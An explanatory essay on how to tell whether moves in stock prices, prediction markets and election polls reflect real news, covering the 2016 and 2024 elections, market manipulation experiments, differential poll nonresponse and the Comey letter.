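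Researchers can guard against false alarms by repeating the whole calculation on *placebo dates*, when the event did not happen, and counting how often an "effect" of the same size appears. This matters most when there is one company and one event, as in many lawsuits. *Valid Inference in Single-Firm, Single-Event Studies* reports that in such cases the standard test is poor at both avoiding false alarms and detecting real effects. It recommends ranking the move among the share's actual past moves instead of assuming those moves follow a bell curve.

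Placebo dates have to resemble the real one, because the normal size of a move differs between midnight on a quiet Monday and a busy Friday afternoon, and between a calm year and a crisis. Even well-chosen dates can show only that a move was unusual, not which of two simultaneous events caused it.

### The 2016 election

Wolfers and Zitzewitz took many of these precautions in October 2016, when they estimated how investors would react if Donald Trump beat Hillary Clinton. They studied the first televised debate, on the evening of 26 September. Between 9 and 11 p.m., Clinton's price on Betfair rose from 63 to 69 cents, and S&P 500 futures, which trade overnight, rose 0.71%.

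Before an election, the price of the index should be an average of its value under each winner, weighted by their chances:

index = p × C + (1 − p) × T

Here p is Clinton's chance of winning, C is the value of the index if she wins and T is its value if Trump wins. If the debate changed only p, the change in the index equals the change in p times the difference between C and T. Dividing the 0.71% change in the index by the 0.06 change in p gives a difference of about 12%. Investors seemed to value the S&P 500 at about 2,229 points under Clinton and 1,975 under Trump.

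They compared the 0.71% move with the same two hours on every Monday since 2010. About 1% of those Mondays had a larger move, so it was rare, but a bell curve with the same standard deviation, 0.18%, would predict a move that large less than once in 10,000 evenings. They found no economic news that evening that could explain it. The Mexican peso, which stood to lose from Trump's trade plans, rose 1.76%, about 15 times its standard deviation for those hours.

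Other events gave less precise results. On Friday, 7 October, just after 4 p.m., *The Washington Post* published a tape in which Trump boasted of sexually assaulting women. His chances fell from 26% to 18% over the weekend, and futures reopened 0.26% higher. Because the index typically moves 0.4% over a weekend, the rise was consistent both with no effect and with a 12% difference in share prices between a Clinton win and a Trump win. On 28 October the director of the FBI announced that the bureau was again looking into Clinton's emails. Her chances dropped from 82% to 77% within an hour, and futures fell about 0.8%, which implied a difference of 16%. The day before the vote, *The stock market doesn't like the idea of a Trump presidency* (Zitzewitz, 2016) forecast that shares would rise about 2% if Clinton won and fall about 10% if Trump did.

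The columnist Noah Smith raised two objections before the vote. First, other economists had found no correlation between Trump's odds and share prices over the whole campaign. Second, Clinton's calm debate performance might have reassured investors about Clinton herself, which would have raised C as well as p. Wolfers and Zitzewitz had considered the second possibility and thought it unlikely, because investors had watched her in public life for decades.

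They had also noticed a problem with the 11% estimate themselves. With a gap that large, the election alone should have given the index a likely change of about 5% in either direction over the next six weeks. But option prices implied a likely change of about 5% from all causes together, which left nothing for other news to contribute. They suggested that their estimate might be too high, since the data were consistent with any gap from 6% to 18%.

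Professional investors made similar forecasts. According to Fortune (2016), the hedge fund Bridgewater told clients that the Dow would drop 10% if Trump won, and Citigroup predicted a 3% to 5% fall in the S&P 500. These forecasts seemed right for a few hours on election night. Just before 1 a.m., Gandel (2016) reported in *The Stock Market Has Dropped as Much as It's Allowed to* that futures had fallen 5%, the most the exchange allowed, and that trading had halted. But prices began to recover at about 2 a.m. The S&P 500 closed higher that day and was up about 2.5% by early December.

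Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2018) later reported in *The "Standard Error" of Event Studies* that four separate events before the election had pointed to a fall of 11%. They concluded that "today's event study may not reveal tomorrow's market expectation". Because the four events agreed, the forecast looked more reliable than it was. Averaging several events reduces random error, but all four reflected what traders believed before the vote and could not show whether those beliefs would last after it.

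A reporter argued on NPR (2016) that the economists had measured investors' views correctly and that investors then changed their minds, while his editor thought the economists had been wrong. Each was partly right, because the initial plunge suggests that traders had feared a Trump win, but the forecast was about where prices would settle.

Several explanations for the reversal followed:

- Investors changed their view of Trump's priorities. This was the main explanation in Zitzewitz (2016), in *Markets were wary of a Trump presidency. What changed?*. Trump's victory speech named only one policy priority, infrastructure spending. The yield on 30-year Treasuries rose from 2.63% to 2.88% that day, its largest daily rise since 1996, as one would expect if investors foresaw more government borrowing. Shares and currencies in Latin America and East Asia, which had most to fear from trade barriers,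 stayed down.
- The recovery fed itself. A crash would have weakened Trump in Congress, Zitzewitz suggested, and pushed the new president toward trade barriers that need no vote. Rising prices made tax cuts more likely instead.
- Investors had failed to imagine a Trump presidency. Wolfers, whom Econbrowser's *Mr. Trump and the markets* quotes, thought people had judged the prospect differently before they woke up to it. He suspected that they had dwelt on the most striking differences between the candidates, such as temperament, and overlooked much else that affects profits.
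- Investors were relieved to have a clear result. The Mercatus Center's *Markets Weren’t Spooked by a President Trump* argued that this outweighed their immediate worries.

The change in expected policy is the best-supported explanation, because it accounts for which prices recovered and which did not. *Company Stock Reactions to the 2016 Election Shock* also found that companies with high tax bills gained, as they would if investors expected tax cuts. But the change in expected policy doesn't explain the timing well, since Trump had promised tax cuts and infrastructure throughout the campaign. Relief at a clear result can't explain why shares first plunged as the result became clear.

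The reversal may not need a special explanation. Zitzewitz counted 30 days in the previous eight years when the S&P 500 moved at least 3% outside normal trading hours. On about a fifth of those days the move had completely reversed by the next close, and on another fifth it had more than doubled. Overnight traders are a small sample of investors trying to guess what the rest will do in the morning.

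### What forecasters can do beforehand

Forecasters of elections, wars or new technology rarely have minute-by-minute prices, but they can adopt the most useful part of the method by committing themselves before the event.

The simplest step is to write down the reasons for a forecast and what would change it, in which direction and by how much. A dated note stops forecasters from crediting a revision to whatever news is most prominent when somebody asks about it.

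Conditional questions make this more exact. Suppose a forecaster gives a bill a 40% chance of becoming law. She puts the chance of committee approval at two-thirds, and gives the bill a 55% chance if the committee approves it and a 10% chance if not. Her numbers are consistent, because two-thirds of 55 plus one-third of 10 is 40. If the committee approves the bill and she moves to 55%, the approval accounts for the 15-point rise. If she moves to 65%, she needs another reason for the remaining 10 points.

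The 15 points measure what she learned from the approval, which may be more than the approval caused. The committee may have approved the bill because public support was growing, and that support would have helped the bill anyway. The Fed's announcements pose the same difficulty. Conditional answers can also change when the event happens, as the traders' did in 2016.

The best protection for a group forecast is a fixed panel, in which the same people answer the same question before and after the event. Suppose 40 forecasters give an average of 22% before a court ruling, and 60 give an average of 30% after it. If the average among the 35 people who answered both times rose only from 21% to 23%, most of the eight-point rise came from a change in who answered. The organisers should also survey the panel in months without a ruling, as a placebo. If its average often changes by two points anyway,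 the ruling may have had no effect.

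## What does a jump in a prediction market show?

Moves in a prediction market look the easiest to interpret because the price already reads as a probability. If the prices are accurate, the exact weight of a jump as evidence can be calculated, as David Pennock and colleagues showed in *Modeling Information Incorporation in Markets, with Application to Detecting and Explaining Events* (2013). A rise from 50 to 60 cents takes the odds from 1 to 1 up to 1.5 to 1, so that rise must be 1.5 times as common before events that go on to happen as before events that don't. Prices from 22 election markets on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small exchange at the University of Iowa, fitted the rule fairly closely. But the rule covers only the outcome, so it doesn't show who moved the price, why they did, or whether anyone changed their mind.

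### Whose opinion is the price?

The latest trades and offers set the price, so people who think the price is about right, or who have no money left to bet, don't affect it.

Suppose ten people bet on an event. Nine have $100 each and think it 40% likely. The tenth has $1,100 and thinks it 70% likely. All of them care only about expected profit, so they stake everything. Every "yes" contract needs a matching "no" contract, and the pair costs a dollar. The market balances at 55 cents, where the tenth bettor's $1,100 buys 2,000 "yes" contracts and the others' $900 buys 2,000 "no" contracts at 45 cents. The average belief is 43%, and none of the bettors thinks the chance is 55%.

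If the rich bettor now stakes another $500, the price rises to 64 cents, though nobody has learned anything. If news instead persuaded all nine of the others to raise their estimate from 40% to 50%, the price would stay at 55 cents, because they would still think "yes" too expensive and stake everything against it.

The economist Charles Manski analysed markets of this kind in a 2004 working paper. In his analysis, the price equals the share of the money held by people who think the event is likelier than the price implies. If wealth is unrelated to opinion, a price of 70 cents means that 70% of bettors put the chance above 70%. The average belief across all bettors could then be anywhere from about 49%, if those bettors are only just above 70% and the rest are at zero, to about 91%, if those bettors are certain and the rest are only just below 70%.

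Real bettors rarely stake everything. In *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006, quoted in Quotables 2018) assume more cautious people, who bet in proportion to their wealth and to the gap between their belief and the price. The price then equals the average belief exactly, as long as richer bettors are no more optimistic than poorer ones. They argue that the two are usually close under other assumptions too. In *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium*, Gjerstad (2005) also traces Manski's large gaps partly to the assumption that bettors don't mind risk. Unequal wealth still matters when bettors are cautious, though. The price in the example would then be the average belief weighted by money, or 56.5%, which is still far from 43%.

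Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) called Manski's result something of a red herring, because the case for these markets is that their prices predict well, not that they equal the average belief. That is a good defence of the price as a forecast, but it doesn't support a commentator who sees a jump and writes that "the market now thinks" something new. The jump may show only that someone put in more money.

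### What happens after an order that carries no information

After a large purchase, other traders may buy too because they can't rule out that the buyer knows something. The dealer who raises a price from 50% to 55% after a single purchase does so for the same reason. If the other traders conclude that the buyer knows nothing, they can profit by betting the other way, which pushes the price back.

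How far the price moves back depends on the traders. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, simulated a market of eleven people with beliefs spread evenly from 0% to 100%, then had an outsider push the price from 50% to 55%. On average, the price recovered about 40% of the way. The people who disagreed had limited money and didn't want to risk all of it, while the outsider's stake stayed in the market, like the extra $500 above. Adding traders made the recovery faster and more complete. When traders treated the price as the best available evidence, it did not recover at all.

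They then tried it on real markets, choosing 817 questions between December 2023 and April 2024 on Manifold, a site where people bet with a play currency that they could convert into donations to charity. A random third of the questions got a "yes" bet just big enough to raise the price by five percentage points, another third got a "no" bet that lowered it by five, and the rest got nothing. Because they assigned the bets at random, the bets carried no information, and any lasting difference between the groups was an effect of the trades.

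| Time since the bets | Gap between "yes" and "no" groups | Share of the gap that had closed |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 10 points | none |
| 1 week | 7.5 points | 25% |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31% |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44% |

In these markets, more than half of the price change caused by a random bet remained after two months. Researchers often treat lasting price changes as information and fading ones as noise, as Brogaard and colleagues did for American shares. Applying that rule here would have misclassified most of the effect of a random bet as information.

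Prices recovered more in busier markets, by 33% in a week where the number of traders was above the median and by 17% where it was below. They recovered by 47% where the forecasting site Metaculus carried the same question, which gave traders another estimate to check against, and by 23% elsewhere, though that difference could be chance. A follow-up moved prices by four points instead of five on 110 Manifold markets that paid out in real money, and gave similar results.

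The experiment is weaker evidence about the biggest markets. The average question had attracted 27 traders, and Rasooly and Rozzi left out questions whose price would have cost more than about $2 to move. In an earlier experiment at racetracks, the economist Colin Camerer placed large bets on random horses and cancelled them about 12 minutes later, and the effect seems to have vanished within about 20 minutes. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that small shocks last because the new price still looks plausible. Their model predicts that a five-point shock would last longer in a very large market, because undoing it would cost more, but nobody has tested this.

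### The French trader of 2024

In October 2024 Donald Trump's price on Polymarket, a large exchange that records its trades on a public blockchain, rose from about 50 cents to more than 60, while the polls barely changed. *The Wall Street Journal* traced much of the rise to $30 million in bets. Polymarket later identified the bettor as a French trader, whom the press called the "Trump whale".

People offered several explanations at the time. The buyer may have wanted to make Trump look like the winner, to influence voters or donors. He may have hoped that small bettors would follow him so that he could sell to them at a higher price. He may have known something the polls had missed, or he may just have been rich and confident. All four are consistent with a price that rises because one person buys a lot.

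*Polymarket users have wagered $3.2 billion on the outcome of the election* (Confino, 2024) reports that most of the money was on Trump by election day. The French trader's $30 million was only about 1% of the $3.2 billion total, but it could still have moved the price. The total counts every trade over many months, while an order's effect depends on how many offers are available to trade against at the time.

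Trump won, and the trader was set to make almost $50 million. Marginal Revolution's *Prediction Markets for the Win* (2024) concluded that he had moved the price toward accuracy, against his own interest, since each purchase made the next one more expensive. He was still holding his bets when the votes came in, which counts against the theory that he planned to sell to followers. He also told the *Journal* that he had paid for his own polls, which asked people how they expected their neighbours to vote. If so, his orders carried information, though other traders had no way of knowing that in October.

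The result is much weaker evidence about whether the price was right. Economist Writing Every Day's *Big Win for Prediction Markets* (2024) pointed out that the markets gave Trump about a 60% chance before any polls closed, while most statistical models had the race near 50–50. His win was 1.2 times as likely under a 60% forecast as under a 50% one, so someone who had thought the two forecasts equally credible should have moved only to about 55% in favour of the markets. Saiegh's *Forecasting the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election* concludes instead that prediction markets tended to overestimate Trump's chances and that forecasts based on share-index options did better. A single election that Trump won can't show that 60% was too high, so that conclusion depends on the benchmark.

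The trader's side bet that Trump would win the popular vote is better evidence about his judgment, because many observers thought that outcome unlikely. If other bettors gave it one chance in four and he gave it three in four, Trump's popular-vote win would triple the odds that the trader's estimate was the better one. But he won both bets on the same night for much the same reasons, so they are closer to one success than to two. Even if he was right about the election, the October rise could still have come mostly from his money, with few other people changing their minds.

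### Comparing one exchange with another

If news had raised Trump's chances, his price should have risen on every exchange. Clinton and Huang compared more than 2,500 political markets on four exchanges over the last five weeks of the 2024 campaign in *Prediction Markets?* (2025). Prices for identical contracts differed across exchanges, and their daily changes were only weakly correlated. *The perils of election prediction markets* (Good Authority, 2025) reports that prices in the national race also often jumped and soon reversed, which could happen when traders overreact to news and then correct themselves.

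We would expect traders to close price gaps between exchanges, because they can profit from them. If a Trump contract costs 60 cents on one exchange and a Harris contract costs 37 cents on another, buying both costs 97 cents and pays a dollar whichever candidate wins. Clinton and Huang found that the Trump and Harris prices did not add up to a dollar on 62 of the 65 days before the election, and that chances to profit this way became more common as the vote approached. Some of the gaps were probably too small to cover fees. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, add that exchanges list the same event separately, without a shared definition, so traders must tie up money on each exchange and may be unable to make the exchanges treat the contracts as equivalent. They conclude that a price reflects the beliefs of one platform's users,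 not a global consensus.

Comparing prices across exchanges is an easy way to check the likely cause of a jump. When a price rises eight points on one exchange and hardly at all on the others, the cause is more likely to be a buyer on that exchange than public news. The check is less reliable when the price jumps on all of them, because traders on one exchange may be copying a jump from another rather than reacting to news.

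### Which jumps become news

In Free Systems' *When Predictions Become News*, political scientist Andrew Hall imagines a tied presidential race in October 2028 in which JD Vance's price suddenly surges. CNN covers the spike minute by minute, Democrats call the market rigged, Republicans say the price is justified, and nobody can work out what happened. CNN and CNBC already have partnerships with Kalshi, and the publisher of *The Wall Street Journal* has one with Polymarket.

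Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket*, measured how often price jumps and press coverage occur together. They searched 173.7 million Polymarket trades from 2024 and 2025 for *dislocations*, which are price changes of at least five points during a burst of one-sided buying or selling. A burst qualified if it was in the top tenth for that market over the previous 30 days. They excluded the last 48 hours before each question resolved, when prices move to 0 or 100 anyway, and found 44,976 dislocations in 9,590 markets.

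To study press coverage, they collected 6,990 English-language articles that mention prediction markets. A language model picked out 1,582 sentences that quote odds and matched 918 of them to specific markets. Two people checked a sample of 303 without seeing the model's answers, and the first agreed with about 98% of its choices.

They then compared each market with itself and found that, in the days after a dislocation, articles cited its odds at a rate about 33% higher than in its ordinary weeks. To test whether chance could explain the difference, they shuffled the "dislocation" and "ordinary" labels on the weeks 1,000 times, always within the same topic and calendar week. Almost none of the shuffles produced a difference that large. The link held in both years for sports, politics, finance and cryptocurrency, but not for technology, culture or the weather.

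The size of a jump mattered least of the three things Ibrahim and Zaki compared, though they had expected it to matter most. The odds of a citation within three days were about 84% higher for a market with one standard deviation more earlier trading volume, their measure of prominence. A difference of one standard deviation in the cost of moving the price went with 35% higher odds, and the same difference in the size of the jump went with 17% higher odds. Readers therefore mostly hear about jumps in prominent markets, and a reporter who quotes a jump has usually not picked it for being unusually large.

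Journalists cited only about 1.4% of dislocations within a week. To combine this rate with cost, the researchers estimated the net buying or selling that typically accompanied a five-point move in each market and divided it by the share of such moves that journalists cited.

| | Least prominent fifth of markets | Most prominent fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Net trading that goes with a five-point move | $5,171 | $56,927 |
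| Share of dislocations cited within a week | 0.55% | 6.93% |
| Trading per cited move | about $0.9 million | about $0.8 million |

Across all five groups the last figure stays between $0.7 million and $1.0 million, so pushing up the price in an obscure market is not a cheap way to get into the newspapers. The figure varies far more by subject, from about $293,000 in culture and $455,000 in politics to $5.6 million in sports. Nobody could count on buying coverage at these prices, because the calculation assumes that journalists would cite a manufactured jump as often as a real one. It also uses only the 43% of contracts in which the researchers could detect an effect of trading on the price. The true cost could also be much lower, because someone who pushes up a price ends up owning contracts that they can resell. A campaign could easily afford a million dollars, though most bettors could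 not.

The 33% rise in citations does not show that journalists react to prices, as Ibrahim and Zaki acknowledge. Suppose a court rules on Tuesday morning, and traders immediately push the price up eight points. On Wednesday, newspapers cover the ruling and quote the odds. Citations have risen after the jump, although every reporter was responding to the ruling. In one check, the researchers counted only citations on later days and still found a rise of about 27%, but Wednesday's coverage would be included in that count too. Separating the two explanations would require a change in the displayed price without any news, such as one caused by a technical failure.

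### Trades that come before the news

Sometimes a market jumps before the cause is public. A reporter who has to explain Monday's rise will choose among Monday's stories, even if the real cause is a decision announced on Tuesday.

*Whether Is Not When* (2026) used all 1.24 billion trades recorded on Polymarket and dated 208 geopolitical events by when they were first reported on the web. A day before those reports, prices correctly predicted only 56% of the events. They correctly predicted all 51 central-bank decisions in the study, but those are easier to predict because central banks announce their meeting dates and usually hint at what they will do.

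Polymarket often lists the same question with several deadlines, such as a ceasefire by March, by June and by December. Comparing these prices separates whether people expect an event from when they expect it, and only about an eighth of the information in prices was about timing. An 80-cent contract on a ceasefire by December therefore suggests that a ceasefire is likely, but it is a poor guide to whether one is close. A small group of large accounts made most of the profit from betting on dates. But once the current price was taken into account, their trades did not help predict whether an event would happen within days. The price may already reflect what these accounts know by the time anyone can see their trades.

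Benzinga mentions large and suspiciously well-timed bets on military operations in Iran and Venezuela. Timing alone is weak evidence of a leak, because if 1,000 people each buy a fairly priced ten-cent contract, about 100 of them will win, and reporters will look only at the winners. Five unrelated ten-cent wins in a row by one account are stronger evidence, since luck would produce that streak once in 100,000 tries.

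Benzinga also reports a case in which traders influenced the outcome they had bet on. The researcher Ruizhe Jia described traders who bought "up" on a Polymarket contract about Bitcoin's price, then bought Bitcoin itself in the last seconds to raise the price enough to win. Sudden orders in the final ten seconds, and price changes that quickly reversed, appeared only after Polymarket launched the contract. That comparison is much stronger evidence that the bets motivated the trades than the trades alone would be.

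A weak link between news and later prices is harder to interpret. In *CausalAlpha*, Azqueta-Gavaldón and Ureta (2026) counted war, energy and political stories on six Telegram channels over a year and found little effect on financial prices from one day to the next. They suggest that markets absorb such events before the media cover them. But they counted stories by keyword, averaged the counts over seven days, and used channels that mostly follow the war in Ukraine, so their measure could be too crude to detect a real effect.

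### Asking software for the cause

A program can at least apply the same standard to every jump. An early one, built by Pennock and colleagues, found the largest price swings on the Iowa exchange and ranked words in online news by how well they distinguished the period before each swing from the period after. In three cases the top words gave a sensible explanation, but three are too few to estimate how often the method fails. Any subject that happens to enter the news in the same week will also rank highly.

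Language models can judge both what a story means and which words it uses. In *Building Social World Models with Large Language Models*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave a model a contract's price before and after a change, and up to 30 news items from the preceding days. The model scored how well each item explained the change and could answer that none did. The data covered more than 3,000 markets on Kalshi and Polymarket.

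The share of changes attributed to news depended heavily on which model judged them. A large model found a news cause for 11.9% of changes, and a smaller one for 47.8%. Neither figure measures how many changes news really caused, because there is no list of true causes to check against. The differences between exchanges are more informative. On Kalshi, the method found a cause for 19% of changes, and 17% of large moves later reversed. On Polymarket, it found a cause for 10%, and 42% of large moves reversed. The reversal rates don't depend on the model's judgments, and they support the researchers' view that more of the movement on Polymarket than on Kalshi comes from trading itself.

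Two of their examples show how the scoring succeeds and fails. A contract on a Japanese interest-rate rise in December 2025 went from 69 to 84 cents, and the model plausibly credited an article, published before the jump, saying that the Bank of Japan would weigh the pros and cons of a rise. Another contract, on whether the cryptocurrency Ethereum would reach $6,000, fell from 32 cents to 22.5 and then bounced back. The model gave 0.75 out of 1 to an article reporting that Ethereum was trading flat, and it used the same article to explain both rises and falls in other Ethereum contracts.

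Yu and colleagues also trained a second model on the first model's attributions to predict changes without seeing them. On Kalshi, it got the direction right for 84.5% of the changes that the first model had linked to a story, but for only 58.9% of all the changes in the test. On Polymarket the two figures were 68.5% and 53.5%, and a method that used only past prices reached 59.2% over all changes. The higher figures cover only changes that the first model selected after seeing how the price had moved, and a forecaster can't make that selection in advance.

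## Why do explanations of polls and election results go wrong?

In October 2024 a French trader's bets pushed up Donald Trump's price on Polymarket while the polls barely moved. At other times polls swing by several points even though hardly anyone has changed their mind. Campaign reporters explain these swings much as financial reporters explain moves in the stock market. After the vote they also have to explain the result, with only one result to work from.

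### Swinging polls and predictable results

At one point in the 1988 American presidential race, the Democrat Michael Dukakis led George H. W. Bush by 17 percentage points, but he lost by 8. Journalists attributed the reversal to Bush's attacks on Dukakis, advertisements about a murderer who had committed rape while on leave from a prison in Dukakis's state, and pictures of Dukakis looking foolish in a tank.

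But the result had been predictable. In *Party Competition and Media Messages in U.S. Presidential Elections*, Gelman and King compared the polls with a model by the political scientist Steven Rosenstone that used economic and political data but no polls. In early September 1988, national polls missed the Democrat's eventual share of the two-party vote by an average of 2.8 points, and Rosenstone's model missed it by 0.2. In mid-July 1984, the polls missed by 5.3 points and the model by 0.3.

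Rosenstone's model predicted the result correctly without any information about the advertisements or the tank, so these probably made little difference. Gelman and King doubted that the forecasters had just been lucky, since several other models had also done well.

They also judged the 1988 campaigns by the standard reporters had used until then, that a candidate should "act presidential" and leave the attacks to others. By that standard Dukakis had run the better campaign, because Bush was the first modern candidate to attack his opponent directly. Gelman and King suspected that if Dukakis had won, reporters would have kept the old standard and described Bush's campaign as desperate.

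Gelman and King (1993) argued in *Why Are American Presidential Election Campaign Polls So Variable* that polls move so much because people answer early ones without knowing much about the candidates. They learn more during the campaign. For example, the paper's notes report that the share of people who saw Dukakis as a liberal rose from 35% in July 1988 to 51% in October. By November, most people vote according to their party, their ideology and the state of the economy, which are roughly what the models measure. Gelman and King called these informed choices *enlightened preferences*. They said they could not prove the theory, but it fitted more than 67,000 interviews from the 1988 campaign.

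Polls may tend to move toward a predictable result whatever happens during the campaign, in which case events along the way get credit for movement that would have happened anyway. Suppose forecasters expect a candidate to gain eight points over ten weeks, or 0.8 points a week. If she gains one point in the week of a big speech, only 0.2 points are left to attribute to the speech. In 2010 the forecaster Nate Silver wrote instead that polls were about equally likely to move toward either candidate. Washington Monthly's *A Non-Random Walk Down Campaign Street* (2012) disputed his claim with the example of 1988.

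Events in a presidential campaign may also matter more than the final result suggests, because the two sides have similar money and expertise and can correct their mistakes. Gelman and King expected events to matter more in primaries, where candidates of the same party agree on most issues. The forecasting models' record covers few elections, and their forecasts for 1992 varied widely in quality. A model accurate to within a point also can't predict the winner when the candidates are half a point apart.

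### Who answers the poll

Gelman and King considered whether supporters of a struggling candidate avoid telling pollsters their choice. They rejected the idea because the share of undecided people rose and fell together among Democrats and Republicans. But that test covered only people who agreed to an interview, so it could not detect people who had stopped answering the phone.

A change in who answers can move a poll by itself. Suppose a pollster calls 5,000 Democrats and 5,000 Republicans, all of whom will vote for their own party's candidate.

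1. In a normal week, 10% of each group answer. The poll has 500 Democrats and 500 Republicans, so the race is tied.
2. The Democrat then does badly in a debate. Some Democrats don't feel like talking about politics, and some Republicans are keener than usual. Now 9.6% of the Democrats answer and 10.4% of the Republicans.
3. The poll has 480 Democrats and 520 Republicans. The Republican leads by four points, though nobody has changed their mind.

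Survey researchers call this *differential nonresponse*. Pollsters adjust their samples to match the population by age, sex, race and education, but this does not help if the Democrats who stopped answering match those who still answer on all four. Averaging many polls does not help either, because every pollster is calling the same discouraged Democrats. A high response rate does help. If 80% of people normally answered, the same changes of 0.4 percentage points would produce a lead of only half a point.

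The effect may also reinforce itself. The blogger Mark Palko described this in 2012, according to Statistical Modeling's *Mark Palko, Doug Rivers, and Nate Silver scooped us!* (2022). When a candidate rises in the polls, their supporters become happier and more willing to respond, while the other side's supporters become less willing, so the next poll looks even better for that candidate.

The first debate between Barack Obama and Mitt Romney, on 3 October 2012, seemed a clear case of an event changing votes. Obama had led by about four points in mid-September. Romney led in nine of the twelve polls conducted in the week after the debate, and commentators blamed Obama's poor performance.

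*The Mythical Swing Voter* (Gelman, Goel and colleagues, 2016) gives a reason to doubt that Obama's fall in the polls after the debate was real. He led 51–42 in a Pew Research Center survey before the debate and was tied 46–46 in one after it. The share of respondents who remembered voting for him in 2008 also fell, from 47% to 42%, and the share who remembered voting for his opponent, John McCain, rose from 32% to 37%. Either the debate had changed people's memories of 2008 or the second survey had reached more Republicans. Pew interviewed different people each time, so its data could not show which explanation was right.

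Gelman and colleagues therefore used a fixed panel. They had run daily surveys on Microsoft's Xbox gaming platform, and they analysed 83,283 people who had answered at least once before the debate. Unlike the electorate, the panel was 93% male, and two-thirds of its members were under 30. To correct for this, the researchers divided voters into thousands of groups by age, sex, race, education and state, estimated each group's support for Obama, and weighted the groups by their size in the 2008 electorate.

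With these adjustments, Obama's support fell by six points in the four days after the debate, much as it had in the ordinary polls. When the researchers also adjusted for party, ideology and 2008 vote, which panel members had reported before the debate, his support fell by only two to three points. More than half of the apparent swing had come from a change in who was taking the survey.

They then looked at people who had answered both the week before and the week after the debate. About 0.5% of voters had switched from Obama to Romney and 0.2% had switched the other way. The research organisation RAND had a separate panel of 3,666 people, about 80% of whom responded each time. Obama's support in that panel never fell below 51%, while in Pew's polls, which fewer than 10% of people answered, it dropped from 55% to 48%. The two panels were very different, but both support the conclusion that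 opinion moved much less than Pew's polls suggested.

People who are less willing to answer polls might also be less willing to vote, in which case the ordinary polls would have been right about the likely result but wrong about the reason. Gelman and colleagues thought this unlikely, because by the third debate Democrats were answering as often as before. Even a fall of two points, though, could decide a close election.

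The result surprised the researchers too, and Statistical Modeling's *Remember that paper we wrote, The mythical swing voter* (2019) says it took them some time to digest. Statistical Modeling's *Don't believe the bounce* (2016) had argued that much of a candidate's rise after a party convention may come from changes in who feels like responding. Reporters can check for this by comparing how respondents in polls taken before and after the event say they voted last time. If the mix of past votes has shifted as much as the headline figure, the event probably changed who answered.

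### Game changers

By one count, reporters called 68 moments of the 2012 campaign "game changers". The political scientists John Sides and Lynn Vavreck found in *The Gamble* (2013) that very few of these moments had a lasting effect. They compared a presidential campaign to a tug-of-war in which the rope hardly moves because both sides are pulling hard. Advertising won votes where one side ran many more advertisements than the other, but the effect faded within days.

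The comparison also shows why a flat poll is poor evidence that campaigning is useless. If each side gains two points from its advertisements, the polls stay flat, but a side that stopped advertising would fall behind. Panels can also show more individual change than the totals do. Gelman and colleagues note that some panels found far more people changing their minds in 2012 than the Xbox data suggested, but the changes mostly cancelled out.

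Some events seem to move votes. The Xbox panel still showed a fall of two to three points after the first debate of 2012. For 2016, Costas Panagopoulos and Aaron Weinschenk reported in the Star Tribune that, allowing for the economy and the president's popularity, Hillary Clinton gained in the polls after the Democratic convention and the first debate. They found no effect from the tape of Trump that *The Washington Post* published in October. But they used ordinary polls, so they could not tell how much of Clinton's gain came from Democrats becoming more willing to respond.

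### Did the Comey letter decide the 2016 election?

On 28 October 2016, eleven days before the election, FBI director James Comey wrote to Congress about Clinton's emails. On 6 November he announced that the emails warranted no new action. Clinton lost Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin, and with them the presidency, by a combined 77,744 votes out of more than 13.8 million.

A month after the 2016 election, Nate Silver concluded that Clinton would "almost certainly" have won without Comey's letter, according to Mediaite's *Clinton Would've 'Almost Certainly' Become President If Not for Comey's Letter*. The main evidence was that her poll lead fell by about three points after the letter, a drop also reported in The Week's *Did FBI Director James Comey tip the race to Donald Trump?* Silver pointed out that moving one point from Trump to Clinton would have given her Florida and Pennsylvania.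 If the letter caused even half of the three-point fall, it could have changed the result.

*An Evaluation of 2016 Election Polls in the United States*, by Kennedy, Blumenthal and colleagues, examined this claim as part of a review commissioned by the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR). The review committee averaged five national polls that had interviewed people continuously. Clinton's lead in this average began to shrink on 24 or 25 October, and the letter came about halfway through the slide. Because each figure included interviews from earlier days, the slide had probably started by 22 or 23 October. The committee then examined all national polls since September and estimated that the letter had immediately cost Clinton about two points, but that the effect had not lasted. It called the evidence that the letter had tipped the race "at best mixed".

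The letter cannot have caused the part of the slide that came before it. One rival explanation is the announcement on 24 October that health insurance premiums under Obama's Affordable Care Act would rise by an average of 25%. Emptywheel's *Obamacare Not Comey Effect* (2016) argued that this fitted the timing better, but that both had probably played a part. Simply Statistics' *Data on the Comey Effect* (2017) found that the premium news seemed to have had the bigger effect. But Kennedy and colleagues' dates are a problem for this explanation too, because they put the start of the slide on 22 October, two days before the premium announcement.

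Dating a change in the polls to within four days is hard, because pollsters interview people over several days. Suppose a candidate's lead drops overnight from six points to two, and a pollster averages the last six days of interviews. If a chart plots each average at the last day of interviewing, the lead seems to slide for six days after the drop. Plotting each average at the middle day instead makes the slide seem to start two or three days before the drop.

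*The Comey effect* (Wang, 2016) charts Clinton's lead by assigning each poll's result to every day on which the pollster interviewed people and taking the median for each day. In the first version of the chart, her lead fell before Comey's letter came out. Wang then moved the whole series three days later to correct for the spread of interview dates, a correction he called "a bit of a kludge". In the new version, Clinton lost four points when the letter came out and about half of the loss lasted, while the premium announcement had no visible effect for days. The correction was reasonable, but the two events were only four days apart, so the three-day shift largely determined which one got the blame.

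Panagopoulos and Weinschenk found only a small, statistically insignificant fall after the letter. They warned that a modest effect would be hard to detect with their method and 130 days of data. A two-point fall that soon faded might also have come from Clinton's supporters losing interest in answering polls for a few days, as Obama's apparently did in 2012.

Polls of the same people before and after the vote show a late movement toward Trump, but not its cause. When Pew interviewed 1,254 voters again after the election, about 11% had voted differently from what they had said earlier. That share is normal, but these voters favoured Trump by 16 points, while in most elections they split about evenly. The movement was also uneven across the country. In exit polls, voters who had decided in the last week favoured Trump by 29 points in Wisconsin but by three nationally. One might expect a national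 news story to have similar effects everywhere, so something else probably affected Wisconsin. Kennedy and colleagues mention several possibilities, such as sceptical Republicans returning to their party and Clinton's campaign neglecting the state.

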